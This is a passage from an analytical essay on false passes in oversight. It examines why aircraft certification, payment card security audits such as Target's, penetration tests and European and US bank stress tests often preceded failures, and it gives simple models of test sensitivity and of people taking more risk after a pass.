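The FAA responded by limiting MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. In 2025 it began to relax its controls. It renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from June, and from 29 September it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks. The FAA had withdrawn this power for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. The power covers individual aircraft built to an approved design and does not let Boeing issue a type certificate. In October the FAA raised the production limit to 42 a month.

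In June 2026, two of the 14 recommendations in the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's 2021 audit were still open. One is for the FAA to update its rule on approving design changes to existing aircraft, so that it covers new technology and exceptions from current standards. The other is for the FAA group that handles pilot training to have written procedures, including formal records of what it approves.

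## Why are companies breached soon after a clean security assessment?

Computer security differs from banking and aviation in that somebody is trying to make the system fail. An intruder can look for weaknesses that the assessment missed, trying one way in after another, and needs only one to work. The assessor has only days or weeks to examine the same network.

### What the assessor examines, and for how long

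Clients commonly forbid penetration testers from doing anything that could interrupt trading. Many also forbid tricking employees, and a client can't give permission to attack a supplier's computers. The testers have a fixed number of days, and their report describes what they managed to do under these limits.

The chance of finding a weakness depends heavily on the number of days spent searching. Suppose a network has one serious weakness, and a skilled person has a 5% chance of finding it on each day of searching. Testers with ten days have about a 40% chance of finding it (1 − 0.95¹⁰), while an intruder with 90 days has a 99% chance. About six in ten tests would therefore end in a clean report on a network that the intruder would almost certainly break into.

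A PCI DSS audit covers much more than attempts to break in. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) count 12 requirements with 79 more detailed items under them. The auditor visits the company, interviews employees and looks at network settings and software updates. The standard also requires a penetration test at least once a year. The auditor does not usually carry out this test, but checks that the company had it done and dealt with the findings, so any limits the company set for the testers also limit the audit.

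The audit covers the systems that handle card data and anything connected to them. A company can make the audit much smaller by isolating those systems from the rest of its network, a practice called segmentation. The assessor can then ignore the rest of the network. But if the isolation doesn't work, an intruder who gets in anywhere may be able to reach the card data.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

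The company under assessment usually chooses and pays the assessor. For a PCI DSS audit, it must choose one approved by the industry's standards council, but it can choose any of them and switch the next year. An assessor who finds many problems costs the client money and may lose the contract. Boeing's representatives faced a similar conflict, although a security assessor at least works for a different company from the one being assessed.

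Trustwave, the assessor that cleared Target, was the largest in this business. In the Star Tribune's *Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others* (2014), a former Trustwave assessor said that he had completed about one assessment a week. He said that someone on a salary of $100,000 could earn another $30,000 to $50,000 by completing as many as possible. Other people in the industry told the newspaper that Trustwave sold cheap audits hoping to sell the same clients more lucrative services. Contracts usually limit an assessor's liability, so a careless audit may cost the assessor little.

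Trustwave declined to comment, and the newspaper did not name the people who made the harshest claims. Trustwave had also performed thousands of audits, most of them with no known breach afterwards. Julie Conroy, a payment security analyst, pointed out that a comprehensive audit of a company as complex as Target would take too long and cost too much. Some of the audits that critics call lax may therefore have been as thorough as clients were willing to pay for.

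An experiment by Rahaman and colleagues on the cheaper part of the system provides better evidence. Most merchants are too small to need an on-site audit, so they fill in a questionnaire about their security, and an approved company scans their website from outside every three months. The researchers built an online shop with 35 deliberate faults, 29 of them within the scope of a remote scan, and bought scans from six services that charged between $250 and $2,995 a year.

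All six services certified the shop while it still had major faults. None of the approved scanners detected three common kinds of fault in web applications. This is partly excusable because a scan of a live shop must not disrupt it, which rules out many of the methods that penetration testers use. But that technical limit can't explain why some services detected a fault that should have meant automatic failure, such as a database open to the internet, and issued a certificate anyway. The experiment did not cover on-site audits like Target's, which outsiders cannot easily test.

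### Target: from certificate to theft

In February 2014 a Target executive told the US Senate that the retailer's systems had been certified as PCI DSS compliant the previous September, according to Digital Transactions' *Target Passed a PCI Inspection Before Breach*. Intruders were inside its network about six weeks after the certification.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the theft from press reports and the work of security companies. The intruders first used infected emails to steal login details from Fazio Mechanical Services, a small refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania that had remote access to Target's network for billing and project management. They did this at least two months before the breach, so they may already have had the login details when the assessor finished.

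The thieves entered Target's network on 12 November 2013. Over the next two weeks they tested malicious software on a few cash registers, and by 30 November they had installed it on most of Target's registers. The software copied card details as they passed through a register's memory. The thieves collected about 40 million card numbers between 27 November and 15 December. They also took names, addresses and other personal details of up to 70 million customers.

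Target's own defences detected the thieves. Earlier that year it had installed a $1.6m detection system from the security company FireEye, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Target May Have Ignored Pre-breach Intrusion Warning*. On 30 November the system caught the thieves installing software to send out the card data. Target's specialists in Bangalore alerted its security centre in Minneapolis, which did not act. Target had also not let the system delete such software automatically. Around 28 November, its antivirus program had already flagged the server involved.

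The stolen card numbers did not start leaving Target's network until 2 December, so the company had about two days to keep them from getting out. The Senate staff acknowledged that the alert had a generic name and that employees who saw frequent alarms might have dismissed it. That could plausibly explain why they missed one alert, but each new installation set off another. Target learned of the theft only on 12 December, when the Justice Department contacted it.

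### What Verizon found, and what the assessor had missed

Two days after announcing the breach, Target had Verizon consultants attack its network. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), the website of the journalist who first reported the theft, obtained the consultants' confidential findings. Target would neither confirm nor deny that the documents were genuine.

The consultants, working from inside the network, found "no controls limiting their access to any system", including the cash registers. They broke into a deli scale in one store and used it to communicate with the checkouts in another. They also found default passwords and missing security updates, and cracked 86% of about 547,000 passwords within a week. Target had a good program for scanning its systems for such weaknesses but often fixed them late or not at all.

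These findings are hard to reconcile with the certificate. Target told investors in its annual report that the certificate covered "the portion of our network that handles payment card information", a narrower description than its executive had given the Senate. An assessor can leave out the rest of the network only if that portion is isolated, and Verizon found that it was not. The assessor probably accepted a boundary that did not exist, since a chain of about 1,800 stores is unlikely to have lost all its internal barriers between September and December.

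The assessor probably also missed many of the weak passwords and outdated systems, or never looked at the machines that had them. The assessor is less clearly at fault for the contractor's access. PCI DSS required a password and a second proof of identity for remote access to payment networks. But the billing system that Fazio most likely used was not formally part of Target's payment network, so the assessor could have applied the standard correctly without checking that system.

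Target, not its auditor, was responsible for the failure to act on the FireEye alerts. An auditor can check whether a company has a procedure for handling alerts, and might ask to see it work, but Target's auditor could not have known in September what employees would do on 30 November. Target may also have ignored earlier warnings. Visa warned retailers about this type of malicious software in April and August 2013, and Target's security staff had reportedly raised concerns about the registers, but it is unclear whether the company did anything in response.

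Either a working barrier or a prompt response might have prevented most of the damage, but a better audit could have provided only the barrier.

### Other companies that passed

The Star Tribune found that by April 2014 Trustwave had cleared at least six other companies that intruders later breached. Dates are available for three of them.

| Company | Trustwave's pass | Breach | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
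| Heartland Payment Systems | April 2008 | from about June 2008 | nearly 130 million records stolen |
| RBS WorldPay | July 2008 | about October 2008 | over $9.4m withdrawn from cash machines |
| Hosting.com | June 2012 | October 2012 | data on more than 15,000 people exposed |
| Target | September 2013 | November 2013 | about 40 million cards stolen |

Heartland processed card payments for merchants. Its chief executive, Bob Carr, said Trustwave's report was full of "glaring errors" and left out one of the company's data centres. Carr had an obvious reason to blame the assessor, and Heartland could have noticed the omission itself. But he also said that even a correct assessment would probably not have stopped the theft, and this claim is more credible because it weakens his complaint.

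These cases don't show that Trustwave was worse than its competitors. Visa and MasterCard kept secret which assessor had checked which merchant, so the newspaper could only compare a public list of payment service companies with a database of breaches. And even if all assessors were equally good, the largest one would have the most breached clients.

Thieves obtained 98,930 card numbers from the clothing chain Forever 21. The company said its assessor had failed to find tens of thousands of card files that it was storing without permission, according to SC Media's *Was Forever 21 wrongly certified PCI compliant?* Forever 21 hadn't known about the files either, because they were inside other files. Some of the stolen numbers came from purchases in 2004, three years before the company says it became compliant. An assessor who relies on the client's list of where it keeps card data will miss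 what the client has forgotten. Ken Stasiak, who ran a rival assessment company, thought either the assessor had rubber-stamped the audit or Forever 21 had decided for itself what the audit would cover.

Marriott's auditors wrongly stated in their PCI DSS reports that certain systems required a second proof of identity, according to Bird & Bird's *Information Commissioner fines Marriott International Inc. £18.4 million*. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), accepted that the hotel group could reasonably rely on its auditors for this, but still fined it for the breach. The ICO also held that following rules for one type of data does not reduce a company's responsibility for the rest, according to Clifford Chance's *Information Commissioner imposes second significantly reduced GDPR penalty* (2020). The audit therefore did not excuse Marriott's handling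 of data that PCI DSS does not cover.

### A certificate two days before the theft

The shortest interval between a pass and a breach was in South Korea. On 12 August 2025 the card issuer Lotte Card held a ceremony to receive ISMS-P, which Asia Business Daily's *Lotte Card Obtains Korea's Top Security Management Certification, ISMS-P* describes as the country's highest certificate for security management. The assessors had checked the company against 101 criteria. On 14 August an intruder began stealing data from its online payment server.

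The financial regulator told reporters that the theft went on until 27 August and affected 2.97 million people, nearly a third of Lotte Card's customers. For 280,000 of them, the stolen data included card passwords and security codes. Lotte Card had first reported a loss of 1.7 gigabytes, but investigators put the figure at 200 gigabytes, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun.

A breach can follow a clean assessment even if the system has not changed in between. The intruder at Lotte Card reportedly used a weakness for which a security update had been available since 2017. The company admitted that it had failed to update one server, which ran a little-used overseas payment service, The Record reported. Lotte Card had obtained its PCI DSS certificate in 2017 as well. Auditors of a management system can confirm that a company has a sound procedure for updates and still miss the one server where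 nobody followed it.

Other Korean certificates left out large parts of the business. SK Telecom's certificate covered customer services such as its membership scheme, but the regulator penalised the company for a breach outside that scope. KT, another telecoms company, had a certificate for some of its IT services, and Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) recommended extending it to the telecoms network.

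### When the penetration test itself was clean

There are few, if any, publicly confirmed cases of a breach soon after a penetration test found nothing serious in the same systems. Test reports are usually confidential, and a client has little reason to publish one after a breach. PCI DSS already required penetration tests from inside and outside the network in 2013, so Target had presumably passed both or fixed the problems they found, but nobody has published the results.

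Verizon's work at Target included a clean test, although it came after the theft. Between 3 and 14 February 2014, the consultants attacked Target from the internet and found some weaknesses, but they could not get into any of the systems they tested. By then Target had begun repairing serious problems within a day or two, which probably helped. But the main difference from the internal test was that the consultants started outside Target's network. If Target had commissioned only the external test, its managers would have received an accurate and reassuring report that didn't cover what someone with a contractor's password could do.

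In a more recent case, the testing itself had a gap in coverage. In 2023 an intruder tried passwords stolen from other websites on accounts at the genetic testing company 23andMe. Over about five months, some 14,600 of 288,000 attempts succeeded. In Britain the intruder logged in to only 611 accounts, but these exposed the family-matching profiles of about 120,000 people, because customers can share information with genetic relatives.

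When the ICO fined 23andMe £2.31m in June 2025, it found that none of the company's penetration tests or security exercises had simulated the kind of attack used to breach it. The attack was already common, and 23andMe's own investigation found eight accounts that intruders may have entered in the same way in 2019 and 2020. The ICO concluded that a simulation would have alerted the company to its exposure. 23andMe had not written reports on its penetration tests, so we don't know whether the results were clean, but even clean results would not have shown whether the company could withstand this attack.

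Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in guidance that the ICO cites, advises clients to point out areas of special concern when planning some kinds of test. This is sensible because clients know their own business best, but a company that has not recognised its main danger won't ask anyone to test for it.

Penetration tests can also find real problems that the client then fails to fix everywhere. At the outsourcing company Capita, the weakness was in how it used test results. After the ICO's decision on Capita, Slaughter and May (2026) advised large organisations to share penetration test findings from one part of the business with the others.

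### Was any breached company compliant?

The payment card industry has long questioned whether companies like Target were compliant when they were breached. In 2008 the grocery chain Hannaford said it had been compliant when thieves took 4.2 million card numbers. Bob Russo, who ran the industry's standards council, disputed this and said he knew of no company that had been breached while compliant, SC Media reported.

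This claim is hard for an outsider to refute, because the decisive judgement about compliance comes after the breach. The card networks regard an audit as a snapshot and typically declare a breached company non-compliant, according to Digital Transactions. Target told investors that it expected to be found non-compliant, even though its assessor had just passed it. Investigators know how the intruder got in, so they know where to look for a violation. If they find one, the company counts as non-compliant, and its breach doesn't contradict the claim.

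Investigators who look for a violation after a breach will usually find one. Suppose that a careful company meets each of the 79 detailed items on 99% of days, and that lapses occur independently. It meets all of them on only 0.99⁷⁹, or about 45%, of days. Real lapses tend to cluster, which would raise that figure, but most companies are less careful than this, which would lower it. Rahaman and colleagues scanned 1,203 online shops from outside and found at least one disqualifying violation on 86% of them.

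If 86% of all companies are non-compliant, then even if compliance gave no protection, ten randomly chosen breached companies would all be non-compliant about 22% of the time. A run of such findings is weak evidence that compliance protects anyone. To test the claim, investigators would have to examine breached and unbreached companies equally thoroughly, without knowing which were which, and compare the two groups. The card networks have little reason to pay for that, and a finding of non-compliance lets them impose fines.

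South Korea's record shows that whether a breached company is judged compliant depends heavily on the certification system. Asia Business Daily's *Get-Out-of-Fines?* reports that by December 2025, 27 of the 263 companies with an ISMS-P certificate had suffered breaches and none had lost the certificate. A company that keeps its certificate can argue for a lower fine. It is unlikely that all 27 Korean companies were compliant when breached American companies almost never were. The Korean authorities have since moved closer to the card networks' approach. Asia Business Daily's *ISMS-P Certification to Be Revoked for Repeated or Major Personal Data Breaches* describes a plan to revoke certificates for serious violations, such as leaking the data of more than 10 million people.

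Russo's claim still has some truth. Many intruders use weaknesses that the standard prohibits. Verizon found default passwords and missing updates at Target, and Forever 21 was storing data that it should have deleted. Companies that met every requirement every day would probably suffer fewer breaches. A company can also pass an assessment honestly in September and no longer comply by November.

But this defense of the standard undermines the audit. If Target was non-compliant in November because its network lacked internal barriers, it was almost certainly non-compliant in September, when the assessor passed it. Banks and customers can see only the certificate, not whether a company meets the standard on a given day.

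### Tests that imitate real attackers

Regulators have begun to require tests with fewer artificial limits. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial companies since January 2025, introduced mandatory threat-led penetration testing. Testers study which groups are likely to attack a company and how, then imitate those groups on the company's live systems. Most of its security staff do not know about the test while it is under way.

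Companies that the authorities select must normally run this test at least once every three years. It must cover critical functions, and the authorities approve its scope. The detailed rules require at least 12 weeks of active testing, or 60 working days. If testers had a 5% chance of finding a weakness each day, they would have a 95% chance of finding it in that time, compared with 40% in ten days. Such a test could also have shown whether Target's security centre would act on an alert, because its staff would have believed the alert was real.

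The DORA test has some of the same limits as older assessments. The company still hires and pays the testers, the results are normally confidential, and a lot can change in the three years between tests. DORA also covers only the financial sector and its technology suppliers, so a retailer like Target would not have to take the test.

PCI DSS has also become stricter, and the last requirements of its fourth version took effect in March 2025. A company must have its network penetration-tested from inside and outside at least once a year and after significant changes, and must repeat the tests after fixing the weaknesses they find. If it relies on isolation to limit the audit, the testers must also check that the isolation works. The version under which Trustwave assessed Target did not explicitly require that check, which would probably have revealed the most serious problem Verizon found.

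South Korea announced a similar change in April 2026. Assessors will carry out penetration tests and ask companies to demonstrate their defences, instead of relying mainly on documents, according to Shin & Kim. Companies will also have to include internet-connected equipment in the certified area, Digital Today reported. That should make it harder to leave out a forgotten server like Lotte Card's, but only if someone knows the server exists.

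There is little evidence yet on whether any of this reduces breaches. Nobody appears to have published a comparison between companies that underwent threat-led tests and similar ones that did not. The first three-year cycle under DORA runs until January 2028, and South Korea plans to implement much of its reform only in 2027. Longer and more realistic tests should find more weaknesses, as Verizon's internal test did. But Target's scanning program also found weaknesses before the breach, and the company did not fix them in time.

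## How often does a pass come before a failure?

AIB, Dexia, the 737 MAX and Target are well-known cases because they failed. Almost every bank, aircraft and large retailer has passed some test, so anyone who starts from failures will nearly always find an earlier pass. Such cases therefore don't show how much a pass is worth.

A collection of failures can at most show the test's sensitivity. The share of passes that precede a failure also depends on how many passes turned out well. Ten banks that passed and then collapsed would be half of all passes if 20 banks passed, but 1% if 1,000 did.

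### Counting the European passes

CEBS published the names of all 91 banks in its 2010 test, so readers can trace what happened to each one. How many failed depends on what counts as a failure. One measure is whether a government rescued the bank within two years of the results, either by putting new capital into it or by taking over all or a large part of it, beyond any support already included in the test. A group of banks that split up in that time counts as rescued if a government rescued its largest member.

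| | Banks | Rescued within two years (at least) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed in 2010 | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| Passed in 2010 | 84 | 15 | 18% |
| Failed in 2011 | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| Passed in 2011 | 82 | 15 | 18% |

The 15 banks that passed in 2010 and later needed a rescue were AIB and Bank of Ireland, Dexia, Marfin Popular in Cyprus, four Greek banks (National Bank of Greece, Eurobank, Alpha and Piraeus), three Spanish groups (Base, Breogán and Jupiter, which became Bankia), three Portuguese banks (Caixa Geral, BCP and BPI) and Slovenia's NLB. These figures are minimums because some support, such as the aid that accompanied the break-up of Germany's WestLB, is hard to classify.

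About 20% of all the banks in the 2010 test needed a rescue, compared with 18% of those that passed. A pass therefore gave investors almost no information about whether a bank would need one. These figures slightly understate the test's accuracy because they exclude two banks that failed it, Hypo Real Estate and the Spanish savings bank CajaSur, which were already under state control and so don't count as new rescues. If they were included, the test would have identified five of 20 troubled banks rather than three of 18, which is still poor.

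The count depends heavily on the choice of a two-year window. Only about four of the 84 banks that passed in 2010 needed a rescue within one year. Many of the later rescues followed Greece's debt restructuring in 2012, which caused heavy losses at the four Greek banks and Marfin Popular. CEBS had excluded a government default from its scenario, so the test missed these five failures more because of that omission than because of errors in calculation.

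A rescue is also an imperfect sign that a bank was unsafe. The Portuguese banks took state capital in 2012 partly to meet a stricter European requirement introduced after the test. Conversely, some banks probably avoided a rescue only because the European Central Bank gave banks about €1 trillion in three-year loans in the winter of 2011–12.

In 2011 the banks that failed the stress test were much more likely to need a rescue than those that passed, partly because failing can itself lead to a rescue. Supervisors then demand capital that a weak bank can't raise privately. But the banks that passed narrowly also did badly. Of the 16 that the European Banking Authority placed between 5% and 6%, at least seven (44%) needed a rescue within two years. Of the 66 that finished higher, at least eight (12%) did, including Dexia. The size of the margin was therefore more informative than the pass alone.

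The 2018 test had no pass mark, so its results can't be tabulated in the same way. Each bank's own capital requirement could have served as one, but the European Court of Auditors found that the EBA had published neither those requirements nor the number of banks that would have breached them.

### Were the predicted losses right?

Researchers can also check a test without waiting for banks to fail, by comparing the losses it predicted with the losses that occurred. This is difficult because the recession in the scenario almost never happens. Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara (2017), in *Backtesting European Stress Tests*, worked around this for the 2014 test, which covered 123 banks. Each bank had reported the losses it expected in every important country under a normal forecast and under a recession. The researchers used the difference between the two to estimate how sensitive each bank's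 losses were to the economy.

They combined growth, inflation and the change in unemployment into a single number, *y*, and fitted this equation to the loss rate *l* that each bank projected:

log[*l*/(1 − *l*)] = α + β × θ × *y*

α is a constant for the bank, β measures how strongly that bank responds to the economy, and θ does the same for the country where it lends. The left-hand side keeps the predicted loss rate between 0% and 100%. The researchers then entered the actual growth, inflation and unemployment, and compared the predicted losses with the provisions in the banks' accounts.

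On average, the predictions were neither too high nor too low. The model explained 43% of the variation in how far actual losses differed from the normal forecast in 2014, and 21% in 2015. Large and state-owned banks did not get easier treatment. But losses in countries with weak banking systems, particularly Italy, tended to be higher than the test implied.

This is good evidence that the 2014 test measured something real, but it is not evidence about bank failures. The comparison excludes 32 banks that had received state aid, because they could assume that they would shrink during the test, and these were also the banks most likely to have been in trouble. Growth in 2014 and 2015 was slightly better than forecast, so the comparison could not show whether the models would be accurate in a deep recession. The provisions also come from the banks' own accounts, and a weak bank may be slow to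 admit that a loan has gone bad.

The same method gave much worse results for 2011, when the normal forecast was too optimistic and the model explained little beyond it. Philippon and colleagues attribute the improvement by 2014 to closer checking by the European Central Bank and new arrangements for supporting failing banks. That is plausible, but the 2011 data were also less detailed, with only a total loss for each bank instead of losses by country, which may explain some of the difference.

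### Correct losses and too little capital

A bank can pass a stress test that estimates its losses accurately and still have too little capital, if the test requires less than the bank needs. In *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests*, Acharya, Engle and Pierret (2013) compared official tests with a benchmark they built from market data. They found that the official loss projections correlated well with later losses, but the tests required too little capital. They blame the regulatory risk weights, which made some assets look safer than they were, especially during the European government debt crisis.

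This fits Dexia, which passed because its capital was high relative to a small total of risk-weighted assets. It also helps explain how projected losses can be roughly right when so many passes prove wrong. In their 2014 journal article, Acharya and colleagues found that ranking banks by their shortfall against risk-weighted assets gave a very different order from the market-based benchmark. An investor who relied on the official ranking would often have worried about the wrong banks, although market prices are an imperfect standard too, since they can be too high before a crisis.

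The Court of Auditors and Philippon's team reached different conclusions about the scenarios, but both may be right because their conclusions concern different tests. Philippon's team found no sign that the 2014 scenarios were milder on growth or inflation for countries with weak banks. The unemployment shock was milder there, which they thought natural because unemployment was already high. The auditors complained that weaker economies often received milder shocks in the 2018 test.

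Philippon's team and the auditors also asked somewhat different questions. Philippon's team asked whether the scenarios were biased, and a milder shock for a country already in a slump isn't necessarily biased. The auditors wanted every country to face enough stress to reveal its weaknesses, and a shock that seems reasonable to a forecaster can be too small to test a bank.

### Tests before a crisis

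Bank stress tests have their worst record in the years before a crisis, when a warning would be most useful. Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (*Stress-testing macro stress testing*, 2012) knew of no stress test of a whole financial system that had identified the growing danger before the 2008 crisis. They argue that this was to be expected because banks look strongest at the height of a boom. Profits are high, few borrowers default and high property prices make the collateral look ample, so a test that starts from these figures needs an enormous shock to produce a failure.

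In *Macro stress tests and crises*, Alfaro and Drehmann compared simple stress tests with what happened in 43 banking crises in 30 countries. For each crisis, they built a simple model of economic growth from the data available beforehand. They then applied a shock one year before the crisis began, equal to the largest amount by which growth had ever fallen short of the model's forecast, and compared the resulting fall in growth with the real one.

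The stress was milder than reality in 67% of the crises, including all 11 that began in 2007 or 2008. The stress was too mild 83% of the time when growth had been strong for the previous three years, compared with 36% after weak growth. Only a little over half of the crises followed poor economic conditions, although most tests are based on the assumption that recessions bring banks down.

These figures can't provide a false-pass rate, because Alfaro and Drehmann selected periods that ended in a crisis. A similar scenario might have been severe enough in the many calm years they did not examine. Their model also predicts growth rather than bank losses. Their results support the narrower claim that a scenario based on the past is often too mild when a crisis comes.

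A scenario can look extreme and still underestimate the losses on a new kind of asset. Borio and colleagues applied a common pre-crisis method to bonds backed by pools of loans, treating them like company bonds with the same credit rating. They assumed that the bonds would default at the highest rates ever recorded for such company bonds, and that the rest would fall in price by three times the worst annual return since 1990. The actual losses were still larger for every rating except the highest.

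### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

From 2002, the US mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to pass a quarterly stress test, in which their regulator, OFHEO, checked whether they had enough capital to survive ten years of bad conditions. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, by Frame, Gerardi and Willen, reports that both companies passed in all 24 quarters to June 2008. The government took control of them that September, and they eventually received $187.5bn.

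The two companies passed 48 times in total. If a false pass is one that came less than a year before the takeover, eight of the passes (17%) were false. If the limit is two years, 16 (33%) were false. The passes are far from independent, because OFHEO repeatedly applied the same model to two similar companies.

OFHEO estimated its model from mortgages issued between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it while the rule was in force, although lenders had changed whom they lent to. During the crisis, defaults were four to five times what the model predicted. The test's scenario was also too mild. In it, house prices fell by 11% from peak to trough, compared with 18% in reality, and they rose for the first two and a half years, when new mortgages are especially vulnerable.

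Frame and colleagues re-estimated the model each quarter and added information such as borrowers' credit scores. That version would have revealed a shortage of capital a year earlier. It would have done so at the end of 2006 if the scenario had used the actual fall in house prices, but nobody could have known that path in advance. The more realistic warning would have come in 2007, when the housing market was already in trouble. Better maintenance of the model would therefore have helped, but these results don't quite refute the view that tests are poor at giving warning in good times.

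The test also ignored future business, and mortgages from 2007 and 2008 caused most of the damage. A perfect estimate in 2005 could have justified passing the loans the companies held then, but been little help in predicting whether the companies would survive.

### Iceland, Banco Popular and Credit Suisse

Of three other banking failures that people often list as false passes, only Iceland's clearly belongs. On 19 August 2008 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) wrote of Iceland that "stress tests suggest that the system is resilient", as Borio and colleagues recall. The country's three large banks collapsed about seven weeks later, in early October. The IMF's statement concerned the system rather than each bank, and the IMF took care in its reports of that period to mention the limits of the models, but the tests had still given a favourable result for an unsafe system.

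Spain's Banco Popular finished near the bottom of the EBA's 2016 test, with a stressed capital ratio of about 7%. That test had no pass mark, so Popular did not formally pass. In June 2017 its depositors withdrew money so fast that the European Central Bank declared it failing, and the authorities sold it to Santander for €1. Shareholders and some bondholders bore the losses instead of taxpayers, so the collapse would not count as a rescue under the rule used for 2010 and 2011. Popular is better evidence that people neglect a weak result when nobody labels it a failure.

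Credit Suisse had not recently passed a stress test either, but on 15 March 2023 the Swiss financial regulator and central bank announced that it met the capital and liquidity requirements for large banks. Four days later the authorities arranged its sale to UBS, with extensive state support. The announcement was probably accurate, but a bank can meet these requirements and still be unable to continue alone. Liquidity requirements are based on the assumption that only part of a bank's deposits will leave in a month, and customers who have lost faith in the bank can withdraw more than that.

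### The American test of 2009

The US test of 2009 had a much better reputation. The Federal Reserve and other regulators examined the 19 largest banking groups, each with more than $100bn of assets, and found that ten needed more capital, about $75bn in total. In the European test a year later, seven of 91 banks had a shortfall.

None of the nine groups that passed needed another government rescue in the next two years, but nine is a small number. Even if each had a 28% chance of needing one, all nine would avoid one about 5% of the time. Most of the nine had received public capital before the test, and the economy began to recover soon after it.

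Frame and colleagues consider the Treasury's backing critical to the test's success. The Treasury stood ready to provide capital to any bank that could not raise enough privately, so regulators could publish bad results without leaving weak banks to collapse. Philippon and his co-authors cite a theoretical study in which a government that can afford to support its banks has less reason to hide their problems and can therefore run a more informative test. Ireland made a similar promise to AIB, but lenders doubted whether the Irish state could afford it.

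Borio and colleagues argue that tests also work better once a crisis has begun, because supervisors know where the losses are and bankers take severe scenarios seriously. Philippon's team summarise a study of share prices on the day of the results, which found unusually large movements for the American banks with capital shortfalls. This suggests that investors had learned something new.

These studies show that the test gave investors information, but they are less clear about why confidence returned. The public money, the frank results and the government's other support all came at about the same point in the crisis. With only one test and 19 banks, nobody can separate their effects from one another or from the effect of timing. The European tests of 2010 and 2011 also published a lot of data, so publication alone was evidently not enough to restore confidence.

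### Should a supervisor publish its models?

American regulators have since argued over how much of the test to reveal. The Federal Reserve calculates the banks' losses itself, and for years it kept important details of its models private. Banking groups sued in December 2024, arguing that the public should be able to comment on models that in effect set banks' capital requirements. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing the models and inviting comments on them and on each year's scenarios. Michael Barr, a governor who had previously led its bank supervision, voted against the proposal and warned that banks could exploit it. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve decided to keep banks' existing stress-test capital requirements until 2027 while it considered changes to the models.

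Banks reasonably complain that a mistake in a secret model can force them to hold too much capital, and that they can't point out an error they can't see. Publishing a model also lets outsiders find errors that favor banks. Because OFHEO had published its equations, Frame and colleagues could reconstruct the mortgage test and show what was wrong with it, but only after the companies had failed.

But a supervisor that must publish and defend every change to its model may update it less often, even when lending is changing fastest. In the same case, the law required OFHEO to disclose its whole model, and any serious change would have meant a cumbersome public procedure. Frame and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why OFHEO left the model alone for so long.

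Banks may also adapt to the test instead of becoming safer. In *Modeling Your Stress Away*, Niepmann and Stebunovs compared the European tests of 2014 and 2016, holding the banks' models fixed to see how much projected losses would have changed. The banks whose projected losses would have risen most under the old models made the model changes that reduced those losses most. Some of these changes may have improved the models, but improvement alone is unlikely to explain why the largest reductions came at the banks that most needed them.

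In the European test, banks can adjust their own models. An American bank could not change the Federal Reserve's models, but if it knew the equations, it could move its money into assets whose losses they underestimate. A bank can already do some of this by studying past results. Philippon and colleagues cite research showing that American banks with high projected losses in 2013 tended to have high ones again in 2014. The researchers recommended more varied scenarios, so that the same banks would not always come out worst.

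The case for publishing the models is strongest if the supervisor can still update them quickly and keep some scenarios secret until banks have finalized their balance sheets. Publishing both the models and the scenarios in advance, with a slow procedure for changing either, would make the American test more like the one that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed 48 times.

### Aircraft and security audits

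There is no comparable false-pass rate for aircraft designs. The US regulator has grounded an entire type of large jet only a few times, including the DC-10 in 1979, the 787 in 2013 and the 737 MAX in 2019. Calculating a rate would also require the total number of approvals, which is difficult to count. The MAX, for example, was approved under an amendment to a certificate from 1967, so it could count as one new approval, one of many amendments, or no new type at all.

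Accident rates per flight are easier to find, but they don't measure how often a certified design proves unsafe. Many crashes result from weather, maintenance or pilots' decisions, and a dangerous design may fly for years before its fault causes a crash. A low accident rate suggests that most certified aircraft are safe, but it can't show what share of unsafe designs the regulator approves, because manufacturers may submit very few of them.

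Of the 263 companies that hold South Korea's ISMS-P security certificate, 27 have been breached, or about 10%. But nobody has compared them with similar companies that lack the certificate. Large companies with a lot of customer data are more likely both to need a certificate and to attract intruders, so the breach rate could be high even if certification helps. The count also leaves out breaches that went unnoticed or unreported.

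The share of passed payment card audits that were followed by a breach can't be calculated, because the card networks kept secret which assessor audited each merchant. Dividing the known breaches at companies Trustwave audited by its thousands of audits would count every unreported breach as a success.

Researchers can learn more by planting faults and checking whether the assessor finds them, as Rahaman and colleagues did with their online shop. They can then measure what the scanners missed without waiting for a theft. The result isn't a false-pass rate for real shops, whose faults may be easier or harder to find.

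## Did passing the tests lead anyone to take more risk?

A test that misses a danger adds to it only if someone takes a bigger risk or drops a precaution because of the pass. AIB, Dexia, the 737 MAX and Target all failed after a pass, but that doesn't show that anyone did either because of the pass. Showing that also requires evidence that someone would have acted more safely without it, such as board minutes that give the result as a reason, or a comparison with similar organisations that had no result to rely on.

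### How much extra risk cancels out a test?

A test prevents harm by stopping some unsafe cases. A licensing effect increases the harm from the unsafe cases that pass. To see which matters more, let *p* be the chance that something is unsafe, and let one unit be the exposure people would accept if nobody had tested it. Expected harm without the test is then *p*. With a test of sensitivity *s*, something unsafe still passes with probability 1 − *s*, and people then multiply their exposure by *k*. Expected harm with the test is

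*p*(1 − *s*)*k*,

which is greater than *p* when

*k* > 1/(1 − *s*).

The break-even point depends only on the test's sensitivity, because the chance that the thing is unsafe cancels out. If the test catches 60% of unsafe cases, people can increase their exposure to 2.5 times its original level before the test does net harm. If it catches 20%, the limit is 1.25 times. For example, if 100 cases are unsafe, 40 of them pass the first test. If people then double their exposure, the expected harm is 80 units, compared with 100 without the test. If they triple it, the expected harm is 120.

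The European bank test of 2010 would have done more harm than good if passing it had led banks to take more than 20% extra risk. It failed only three of at least 18 banks that needed a new rescue within the next two years, a sensitivity of about 17%, so its break-even point was 1.2.

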